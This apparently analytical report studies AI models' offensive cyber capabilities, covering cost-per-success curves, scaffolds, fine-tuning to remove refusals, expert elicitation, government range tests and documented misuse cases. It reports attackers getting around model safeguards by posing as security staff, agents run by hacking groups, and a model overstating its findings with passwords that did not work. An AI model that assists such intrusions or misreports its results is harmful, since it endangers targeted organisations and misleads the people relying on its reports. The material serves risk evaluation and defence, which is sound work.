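| $50 | 35 | $3,532.50 | $100.93 |

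A run is worth continuing while the chance of success from the next dollar is higher than one divided by the current cost per success. At $22.88 per success, for example, the next dollar needs at least a 4.4% chance of producing a success, or the attacker would do better to start again.

The best limit also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. With $100 and unlimited retries, an attacker who stops each run at $5 can afford about 21 runs and has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. With a $50 limit, the same money covers only two runs of average cost, and the chance of at least one success falls to 58%. But an attacker who gets a single attempt should choose the $50 limit, because it raises the chance of success from 20% to 35%. Evaluators who publish only the cheapest point on the curve would mislead a reader worried about an attacker with a single attempt.

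Irregular's network challenge probably had too high a spending limit per run for an attacker who can retry. Its successful runs cost $7.15 on average, while the failed ones must have cost about $42. If, for illustration, every successful run had finished within $15, stopping there would have cut the expected cost of a success from $965 to roughly $350. An attacker wouldn't know the right limit in advance but could learn it after a few successes. A cost calculated at only one limit may therefore be too high, which is why AISI recommends calculating it at several.

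### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The institute's cyber ranges show how far spending helps on longer attacks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and AISI expected it to improve further with more than 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

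GPT-5.5 came next, with two successes in ten according to The Decoder, though AISI's count in May was three. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a second range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the new version was twice as good, but the token limit hadn't changed, so a larger budget can't explain the improvement.

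The first version used at most 333 million tokens per success (ten runs of up to 100 million, divided by three successes), and the second used at most 167 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that the second version's average number of completed steps levelled off before the token limit, at a high number but short of all 32. AISI's expectation in April that more tokens would keep helping therefore held less well for the second version, at least with this scaffold.

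The limits of spending are clearer with cheaper models. In July, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could save almost 98% on easy work by choosing V4-Pro.

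On The Last Ones, however, V4-Pro didn't get as far as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't among the best at hacking even then. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The price of one Opus run would pay for 71 runs of V4-Pro, but if V4-Pro can't get past a certain step, most of those runs will end there. AISI couldn't tell whether these models lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long attack going. An attacker might get around this by using a cheap model for the early steps and an expensive one where the cheap one gets stuck. AISI tested each model separately, so its comparison doesn't show how well that would work.

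Zero Energy was a much harder test. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and took AISI five months to design, build and secure. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

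The two Astra models have the same success rate, but the median cost fell by 61% from one to the other. Once a model succeeds nearly every time on that range, cost and speed are the main things left to measure.

Sol differs from either Astra in what it can do. Sol never succeeded with the amount AISI spent on it, whereas a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost less than a fifth of the $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest attacker. This is good evidence that a better model can matter far more than a larger budget for an older one. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol's success rate stayed at zero, so its results give no basis for predicting at what level of spending it would start to rise.

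Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold that an outside attacker would first have to gain. AISI plans to test attacks with and without this foothold separately in the next version of the range. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer places to attack but also less to search. But the models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.

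The $168 is also the price for someone who has the model without its safeguards. OpenAI told The Guardian that it added tighter safeguards before release and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access to the model's hacking skills. An amateur with an ordinary account would first have to get around these measures. The $168 doesn't include the cost of doing so, and some attackers would fail however much they spent.

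AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% for this network under these conditions.

### Where dollars mislead

**Prices fall quickly.** Irregular gives the example of an attack that costs $500 today and might cost $50 in a year. If the runs in its network challenge became ten times cheaper, $1,000 would buy 248 of them instead of 24, and the chance of success would rise from 64% to almost 100% with no change in the model's ability. Irregular suggests repeating the tests regularly or reporting token counts next to the dollars. Readers need both figures, because token counts don't go out of date in the same way but are a poor way to compare models, since 100 million tokens can cost $85 or $1.19.

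Another difficulty is that expected cost per success assumes an attacker can try again after a failed attempt. Irregular recommends the measure mainly for attackers with limited resources who go after many systems, don't need to break into any particular one, and risk little by failing. It recommends against relying on it for skilled, often state-backed groups targeting one specific live system, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders and close off the way in.

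A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a chance *d* of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited money, the chance of ever getting in is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

The success rate in Irregular's encryption challenge was 1.7% per attempt. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, an attacker who keeps trying has a 26% chance of succeeding before being caught. With a 20% chance of detection, that falls to 8%. If nobody noticed the failures, spending $1,000 on repeated attempts would give a 99% chance of success.

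Detecting an attacker after a failed attempt matters much less when the model succeeds on almost every attempt, because defenders then have to interrupt the first one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team a fair amount of time to do so. AISI's result doesn't show whether the model could have stayed hidden for that long.

Some targets are also more vulnerable than others. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time against 17% of companies and never against the rest. Its average success rate is still 1.7%, so at $3.81 a run, a criminal who tries each company once still pays an average of $224 per break-in. But an attacker who spends $1,000 on one particular company has at most a 17% chance of getting in, because the model never succeeds against the other 83%. Cost per success is therefore a much better guide to how many companies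 will be broken into than to whether a particular one will.

Evaluators' costs can be higher or lower than an attacker's. A well-organised attacker may build a better scaffold and pay less for each run, while a beginner who can't reproduce the evaluators' setup will pay more. A scaffold that costs $20,000 to build adds $2,000 per success for an attacker who succeeds ten times, but $20 for one who succeeds a thousand times. Irregular wants evaluators to add a safety margin for attackers with better methods. It doesn't say how large the margin should be, and evaluators can't work it out from a curve for a single scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues used one deliberately simple scaffold throughout, so they treat their curves as conservative lower bounds.

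Even with a curve, someone has to decide which results are too dangerous, such as a 50% chance of success for $1,000, because company policies require a yes or no. Irregular would base that threshold on what the relevant attackers can afford, which brings back the disagreement about attackers' budgets. But a reader who rejects the developer's threshold can check a different one on the same curve. If the developer had reported only a score at one budget, that reader would have to ask for a new test.

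The most serious limitation is that money doesn't measure skill. Two people with $1,000 can both afford the average cost of Irregular's network challenge, but only one may know how to set up the agent, recognise when it has gone wrong and use what it finds. Separate curves for each scaffold and for different amounts of human help would distinguish these two people better than any dollar figure, but evaluators would need many more runs, and the help is expensive. At the $500,000 a year that Google DeepMind's framework assumes for a security expert, one hour of work costs about $240, more than the entire expected cost of breaking the encryption challenge. Three working days of an expert steering the model would cost nearly $6,000, and a curve that counts only tokens would leave this out.

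## How much scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert work add

The choice between matching the attacker and testing at the maximum matters because some attackers may have better scaffolds, do their own training or employ specialists. If attackers differed only in how many tokens they could buy, the choice would matter very little, because evaluators could run one good scaffold and read each attacker's result off a curve of success against spending. Researchers have measured the effects of scaffolds, training and specialists, though rarely on the same model and tasks, and found gains ranging from nothing to 85 percentage points.

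### What $36 of computing can add

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with very little computing power. Their attacker can't use a stronger model, hints or known solutions, and learns only from whether each attempt worked. They argue that hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because success is usually obvious and the possible profits can justify a long search for a better agent.

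They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag tasks, and tested it on three benchmarks. InterCode CTF has 90 solvable tasks from a contest for high-school students, of which they used 54 for practice and 36 for the test. NYU CTF has 200 tasks from a university's annual contest, and Cybench has 40 tasks from four contests.

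An attacker can spend computing before an attack, to improve the agent in general, or during it. It also matters whether the attacker can reset or duplicate the target. A login page, for example, may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. Against a target that doesn't reset, Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt. They tested five methods:

| Method | What the attacker does | When the computing is spent | Needs a target that resets |
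|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Starts afresh up to ten times | During the attack | Yes |
| Longer attempts | Raises the limit from 10 rounds of commands to as many as 30 | During the attack | No |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model rewrite its instructions after each failure | During the attack | Yes |
| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on its own successful practice runs | Before the attack | No |
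| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign the scaffold's working procedure | Before the attack | No |

All five methods improved the agent. Adding attempts or making them longer helped less and less, partly because the agent often got stuck repeating one command. Self-training needed only 33 successful runs. Five passes over them improved results on new tasks, but after ten passes the model's answers had become too similar, so retrying helped less. Workflow refinement produced a better procedure, though results varied a lot along the way.

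Wei and colleagues then compared the methods at a fixed budget of eight hours (less than $36) on an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. The original agent solved 58% of the InterCode test tasks in a single attempt, on average. Prompt refinement did best, raising this by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81% (0.58 × 1.4). It takes only one extra request to the model per attempt, and it beat retrying with the same instructions. Self-training and workflow refinement are harder to fit into this budget because the attacker first has to collect practice tasks and then train and test repeatedly.

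The gain of 40% compares several attempts with one, so an attacker would get it only against a target that resets. Retries alone can change a score a great deal. If *c* of *n* recorded runs succeeded, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen runs is a success is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that solves a task in 3 of 12 runs scores 25% for one attempt and 84% for five, although the agent itself hasn't improved.

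The experiment is also limited because its model dates from 2024 and its fixed-budget comparison covers only 36 high-school tasks, so each task counts for almost three percentage points. But real attackers could add web browsing, stronger training methods or a person who reads the failed runs. They could also spend more, since the $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest attacker would cover the experiment's fixed budget about 28 times.

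### The same model in a better scaffold

A scaffold can make a much bigger difference. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same InterCode benchmark in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024). With a basic scaffold, the model solved 26 of 85 tasks on the first attempt and 43 within ten. After they improved the scaffold, it solved 79 within five attempts. So at least 36 of the extra tasks came from something other than retries.

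Turtayev and colleagues made simple changes. They showed the model its full history, installed tools that it kept trying to use, and had it write down its reasoning before each command. Using a stronger model for the planning step raised the total to 81 solved tasks. They then removed one feature at a time. Among the scaffold changes, going back to the old way of reading the model's commands caused the biggest loss, eight tasks. A more complex method that explored several lines of attack at once did no better than the simple one.

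The agent occasionally submitted the flag for a different task, so some of the benchmark was probably in the model's training data. This casts more doubt on the final score than on the improvement, because the model had the same training data before and after.

The largest gain appears in attacks on whole networks. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. When Claude Sonnet 4 typed its own commands, using a prompt that an expert had helped write, it captured an important machine or dataset in 3 of the networks. With the Incalmo scaffold, the same model did so in 37. The successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

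Incalmo lets the model choose the next step, such as scanning part of the network or infecting a machine, and has specialised programs carry it out. This avoids a common failure in which the model has a reasonable aim but gets the commands wrong. Other programs keep track of what the attack has found and which machines it controls. With Incalmo, even the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded in most of the networks, and Singer and colleagues conclude that the scaffold mattered more than model size.

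It's debatable how much of this counts as the model's ability, since experts put their knowledge into the programs that carry out each step, and part of the score reflects their work. But Caldera, a conventional attack program with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, made little headway on the ten networks where Singer and colleagues tried it. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could do needs to know how the model and the programs perform together. The result covers only attacks through publicly known flaws.

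Sometimes the scaffold doesn't work with the model. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* describes a test in which Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6, with the same prompt and tools, succeeded in about 1% of attacks with one scaffold and 24% with another. The first scaffold mistranslated messages to and from the model, which interrupted its tools and ended many attacks early. METR would call these failures spurious. An evaluator who had used only the first scaffold would have reported that the model had almost no ability.

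Evaluators also can't find the best scaffold once and use it for everything. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that a scaffold could help one model a lot and hold another back. In *Towards CSI*, the pseudonymous Obvious-Language4462 reports a comparison of five hacking scaffolds, all using the same model, on 33 Cybench tasks. No scaffold was best on every task. A system that let different scaffolds share their findings solved 19 tasks, more than any of them solved alone. Evaluators who want a high lower bound should therefore try several scaffolds, which requires computing power but not much expertise.

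### Fine-tuning

The most thorough test of fine-tuning found that it added very little. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had machine learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect hacking tasks and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. On RAND's scale, that budget alone would be more than a crime syndicate has and would fit a state-backed group (OC4).

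The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell close to zero, but the hacking results didn't change, because the model had never refused those tasks. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The training set had 264 capture-the-flag tasks at high-school, college and unclassified difficulty levels. The model had a command line and a web browser, and the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept professional-level tasks for the final test.

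The trained gpt-oss model did slightly better on those tasks, but the difference was within the margin of error. It still scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold for hacking. On five cyber ranges, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached the High level even after this training.

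Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on a stronger model's successful runs, and separately had it choose the best of several possible next commands. Neither added more than four percentage points. They estimated that retrying could raise the model's score on the professional tasks to 75%, but only with 367 attempts per task. That many attempts might be practical offline but probably not against a live system.

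They think the training did so little because most failures had nothing to do with hacking knowledge. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on good ideas too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these general skills. The model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of runs, and found something useful with it in only 4%.

Wallace and colleagues tested a worst case for training but not for scaffolds. They used a basic scaffold, and they mention the research behind Incalmo as an example of what might have raised the scores. Nobody knows how gpt-oss would have done on the cyber ranges with a scaffold like that. Their training set was also small and contained no unknown flaws in real software. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning on a few hundred puzzles wouldn't have made gpt-oss dangerous, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who combines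 modest training with an excellent scaffold.

Wei and colleagues got an improvement from only 33 successful runs, probably because their older model had much less training as an agent to begin with. That would also fit METR's experience with GPT-4, where OpenAI's further training added far more than METR's later work. If so, attackers gain most from fine-tuning when the developer has left gaps in the model's training.

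*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately removed hacking material from the model's training before releasing the weights. Moonshot says this reduced the model's hacking skills. Anyone with the weights and suitable data can try to restore the missing knowledge, and testing only the released model wouldn't show how much they could recover.

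### What outside experts added

In March 2025, Palisade offered $7,500 in prizes to see whether outsiders could get more out of AI models than its own staff could. Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe two contests between AI agents and human teams in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. They set the difficulty of the first so that Palisade's existing scaffold, ReAct&Plan, would solve about half of the tasks, but four of the seven agents solved 19 out of 20.

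| Agent | Work on the scaffold | First contest (20 tasks) | Second contest (62 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours | 19 | Did not enter |
| Claude Code | Off the shelf, with a prompt | 19 | 5 |
| ReAct&Plan | Palisade's scaffold from 2024 | 14 | 2 |

Google DeepMind's framework implies a rate of $240 an hour for a security expert, so 500 hours would cost $120,000 and 17 hours about $4,000. In the first contest, the extra spending brought no improvement. All of the tasks could run on the competitor's own computer, and an off-the-shelf agent was good enough.

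In the second contest, about two-thirds of the tasks required the agent to connect to other machines, and Palisade hadn't set up its agents to do that. This explains much of Claude Code's low score, but perhaps not all of it. If its five successes all came from the other third of the tasks, the same success rate on every task would have given it about 15, still fewer than CAI's 20. The teams also brought their own agents, which may have used different models.

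A prize may not attract the best people. Petrov and Volkov invited nine companies that build AI for offensive security, and none accepted. The agent that took 500 hours of work came from a company that contacted them unprompted. Still, $7,500 in prize money was enough to show that Palisade had underestimated what models could do on this kind of task. An evaluator could use the same method to check a claim of maximum elicitation, at least for tasks it can make public.

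Experts can also help while the model is running. On the gpt-oss cyber ranges, the model failed completely without hints but had some success with them. Hints helped more than any scaffold or training method in that study. Results with such help don't show what the model can do alone, but a skilled attacker could provide the same help.

### Whether better models need less help

By late 2025, a very simple set-up could compete with strong human teams. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live contests with newly written tasks. They either pasted each task into ChatGPT with a short prompt or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When an answer was wrong, they showed the model the error message. GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 active teams in the hardest contest and ahead of about 90% of the teams in the other two. It solved only ten tasks across all three,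 so a few more or fewer could have changed its position a lot. Sperisen and colleagues found that in 2026 Claude Code solved all of RAND's tasks with plain prompts.

These results suggest that better models need less work from evaluators and attackers. But ChatGPT and Codex are scaffolds too, and OpenAI built into them tools and working procedures that Palisade's researchers had to add by hand for GPT-4o. Part of the elicitation work has therefore moved to the developer, and a novice gets the result with a subscription.

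The best experiment that varies the scaffold while keeping the model fixed tests general computer tasks, not hacking. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks with two recent models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. For each model, success rates differed by at most eight percentage points between scaffolds, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. At the same token price, a success that costs $10 with one scaffold could cost $400 with another. A good scaffold can therefore still bring a task within an amateur's budget, even if models no longer need one to solve it.

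A scaffold can add fewer percentage points to a stronger model's score without being less useful, because a model that already solves most tasks has little room to improve. The better scaffold and extra attempts raised GPT-4o's odds of success about 30-fold, from 26 successes for every 59 failures to 79 successes for every 6 failures. The same 30-fold increase would raise the success rate of a model that already solved 95% of tasks to 99.8%, a gain of less than five points. To find out whether scaffolds help stronger models less, researchers would have to run a weak and a strong model in both a plain scaffold and the best available one, on tasks that are still hard for both models.

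On hard tasks, scaffolds and models have improved together. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, success on the company's hard private tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits better reasoning, training data and scaffolds, but it changed the scaffold along with the models, so the figures don't separate their effects. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, which tested ten models on all 200 NYU CTF tasks, attributes most of the variation in results to the choice of model and the tools in its environment. Installing tools is one of the easiest ways to elicit more from a model.

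The evidence so far suggests that good off-the-shelf agents have removed most of the advantage that custom scaffolds used to give on short, self-contained tasks. It is unclear whether this also holds for long attacks on networks, because Incalmo's large gain came with 2025 models and nobody has published the same comparison with the strongest 2026 models. Token budgets seem to follow a different pattern, since AISI found that newer models made better use of long runs than older ones.

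### The test of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) shows how much of this work government evaluators do in practice. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company planned to publish the weights.

Kimi K3 had a generous budget of up to 100 million tokens for each of its ten attempts at The Last Ones. It completed the range once and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never used any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while the best models did so for 20 on average.

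UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes mention no fine-tuning or scaffold work for Kimi K3, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. In its earlier comparison of open and closed models, AISI acknowledged that it hadn't tailored its elicitation to the open models and had probably underestimated them slightly.

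"Slightly" may be right, but it's a guess. A mismatch as bad as Kimi-K2.6's seems unlikely, because Kimi K3 got about halfway through the range on average, but smaller problems could still have reduced its progress by several steps. Also, with only one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%.

For a closed model, the institutes' approach would give a fair estimate of what a paying customer could do without safeguards. Once a model's weights are public, however, anyone can put in the effort the institutes left out, and continue for years. The decision whether to release an open-weight model should therefore be based on testing closer to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but with a much better scaffold.

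### Which advantages attackers can keep

A good scaffold gives its owner an advantage over other attackers only while it stays private. Singer and colleagues and Wei and colleagues have both published their code, so an amateur can download in minutes what took researchers months to build. The amateur still needs some skill to install it and adapt it to a new model. A public scaffold also doesn't get around a developer's access controls. Singer and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's reasoning models because a safeguard blocked the attacks. Even so, tier-matched testing should give every tier the best public scaffolds.

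Fine-tuned models spread just as easily when the weights are public, because anyone who modifies a model can share the new file. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published versions of many open models that no longer refuse requests. A state agency that steals a closed model's weights can train the model in secret, and outsiders would not know how much the training had improved it.

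Expert attention is much harder to copy than a scaffold. A published scaffold can contain general knowledge about how attacks work, but not what a specialist notices about a particular company's network or about why the latest attempt on it failed. Evaluators also have little expert help, so they are most likely to underestimate the attackers who have the most.

Well-resourced attackers have another advantage that token budgets don't measure. In the study by Wei and colleagues, an attacker can observe a target in advance and build a copy to practise on. The attacker can reset this copy at will, unlike the live system. Building a faithful copy of a whole company's systems takes people, time and inside knowledge that an amateur rarely has. A state agency could refine its prompts, retrain its agent and fail hundreds of times on the copy before first attacking the real network.

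## What real attackers bring to the model

Tier-matched testing assumes that evaluators can find out how much attackers invest in a model, and that attackers in different tiers invest different amounts. The best evidence on both comes from companies that catch people misusing AI and publish what they find. These companies write for defenders and seldom give an attacker's budget or working hours, but they describe what attackers built and how much of the work the attackers left to the model.

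### A state-sponsored campaign in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It ran Claude Code, the same off-the-shelf agent that later solved RAND's tasks, inside its own framework. The framework split each attack into small jobs, gave them to several copies of the model and tracked progress over several days.

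Even this state-sponsored group relied on standard open-source hacking tools, and its own programming went mainly into a scaffold connecting them to the model. Anthropic saw little custom malware and doesn't mention any fine-tuning.

Anthropic estimates that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes. In another, the model spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while a person spent five to 20 minutes. If the shorter human times went with the shorter model times, and the longer with the longer, people contributed only about 3% to 5% of the time in these examples. But Anthropic based its overall estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the group's activity,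 which wouldn't show how long people had spent building the framework elsewhere, the figure an evaluator would most need to match the group.

Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery, so the group had to check its claims. Attackers have to do this checking on a real network, where answers aren't marked as they are in a capture-the-flag task, and test scores don't measure that work. The operators also had to pose as employees of security firms to get the model to cooperate.

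### Working on stolen access

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a French-speaking, politically motivated hacker attacked European parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacker worked alone, like the attackers on RAND's lowest two levels, but tracked 42 targets, got into at least 14, and copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including party members' records.

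The attacker used public agent frameworks and had Claude help build other tools, including a search engine for finding people linked to a political movement by their names. Claude also helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and a practice set-up for testing it. The exploit worked on at least four sites. The campaign ran for about a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model and bill the use to an account.

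Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning low-level hacktivists into serious threats. That may be right, but the company doesn't establish what this person could have done without AI, so nobody can calculate how much AI helped. The logs might look much the same if the person was already an experienced programmer with a political grudge.

Anthropic also caught suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. The affiliates gave the model general goals and often seemed not to understand the systems they were stealing from. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Another affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud account in roughly three hours. The affiliates were worse at protecting themselves, and one exposed a server's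 address and several passwords.

### Automated attacks in late 2026

In November 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that Russian-speaking hackers had used an AI system called exploit_agent to write and launch exploits. According to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, the agent worked without a human in the loop, and the flaws it exploited already had patches. A well-maintained network should therefore have been safe from those exploits. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces.

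Whether it was the first such attack depends on what counts as fully automated. Anthropic had already described operations that ran for hours or days with little human input, although people still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

Another case from Google shows how little preparation an attacker may need. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an intruder, probably after money, who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems. The intruder built an attack framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions, and used it to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. That time included planning and building, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. By comparison, the company behind one of the best agents in Palisade's contests spent about 500 hours on it. Harvesting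 credentials was enough for this attacker, though it is probably much easier than winning a hacking contest.

### How this compares with a test

| | High-effort tests | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Often the newest, sometimes before release | In Anthropic's 2026 cyber cases, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but not the stronger Fable or Mythos |
| Safeguards | Usually off | On, so attackers had to get around them |
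| Time | At least 20 working days under the EU code | From under six hours to about a month, and longer for some groups |
| Computing | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt in AISI's range tests | Total unknown, sometimes paid for by victims |
| Targets | One simulated network, attacked repeatedly | Often 30 to 50 real organisations |
| Human help during the attack | Usually none | From choosing targets to directing every step |

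Attackers generally did less than evaluators to bring out a model's full ability. They used weaker models, and most never asked for the kind of work that a cyber range tests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network.

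The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more low- and mid-skilled attackers using the model in live operations.

Attackers also have advantages that a test usually lacks, such as the freedom to choose among many targets. If a model had an independent 5% chance of breaking into each of 42 organisations, it would get into at least one of them 88% of the time (1 − 0.95^42). An evaluator who ran the model ten times against one equally difficult network would see no success about 60% of the time.

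Some attackers also build on their earlier attempts. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, GTG-10007, whose agents searched for flaws in network equipment around the clock. They tested exploits on copies in their own lab, drew on a growing collection of notes, and kept trying until something worked. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. Evaluators normally start each attempt afresh to estimate a success rate, so their results leave out what a model could gain from months of its own notes.

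Live defences also give attackers feedback. A group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group, had AI agents watch for security products detecting its malware. When one did, the agents rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. A cyber range without defenders can't measure this ability.

The attacker's own money may not limit how much computing they can use, because they can run models on stolen accounts. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's API key to run attacks for about three weeks. SecurityBrief US reports that another intruder switched on AI services in a victim's cloud account and requested more graphics chips to run them. In the earlier calculation, a lone criminal with $500 could afford 50 runs at $10 each, but a stolen key with $5,000 of unused credit would pay for 500. The owner may cancel the key at any time, but evaluators still can't treat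 an attacker's bank balance as an upper limit on tokens.

### Whether the tiers are converging

Anthropic argues that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state hackers and everyone else, so they now differ mainly in what they want. The spies, criminals and hacktivist it describes all used agents to attack many victims at once, which it thinks would previously have taken teams of people. Public frameworks help explain the similarity. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns of intruders using ARTEX and similar AI frameworks designed for security testing. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that a lone Chinese-speaking operator used the same underlying framework as a campaign against Taiwan.

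These methods spread quickly. In February 2026, Google found attackers only beginning to show interest in building AI agents. It later warned that AI was giving attackers with fewer resources the reach of nation-states, as Townsend (2026) reported. By November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly using autonomous frameworks with several agents. Price is no great obstacle, since the median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168.

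Guru and colleagues found that, across the 832 accounts, an attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28²). Attackers using Claude Code also posed about the same risk as those using a chat window. However, Anthropic designed the score to show which cases deserve attention, and it doesn't measure whether attacks succeeded. The sample also includes only people Anthropic caught, so the true link between skill and danger could be stronger if the most skilled attackers avoid detection.

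In June 2026, Guru and colleagues expected scaffolds to become the main difference between dangerous attackers and the rest. GTG-1002 had received the maximum risk score of 100, although its range of hacking techniques was comparable to that of many medium-risk accounts. It stood out because of how its framework connected those techniques. But by September, Anthropic was warning that anyone could download much of the same scaffolding, in which case scaffolding can't distinguish dangerous attackers for long.

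Access to the strongest models may distinguish attackers better. One Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, all of which failed. People who bought what another group, GTG-50021, sold as cheap Claude access got a different model and had their credentials stolen. A state agency that had stolen the weights would already have the model, so it wouldn't need to break in or buy access from a reseller.

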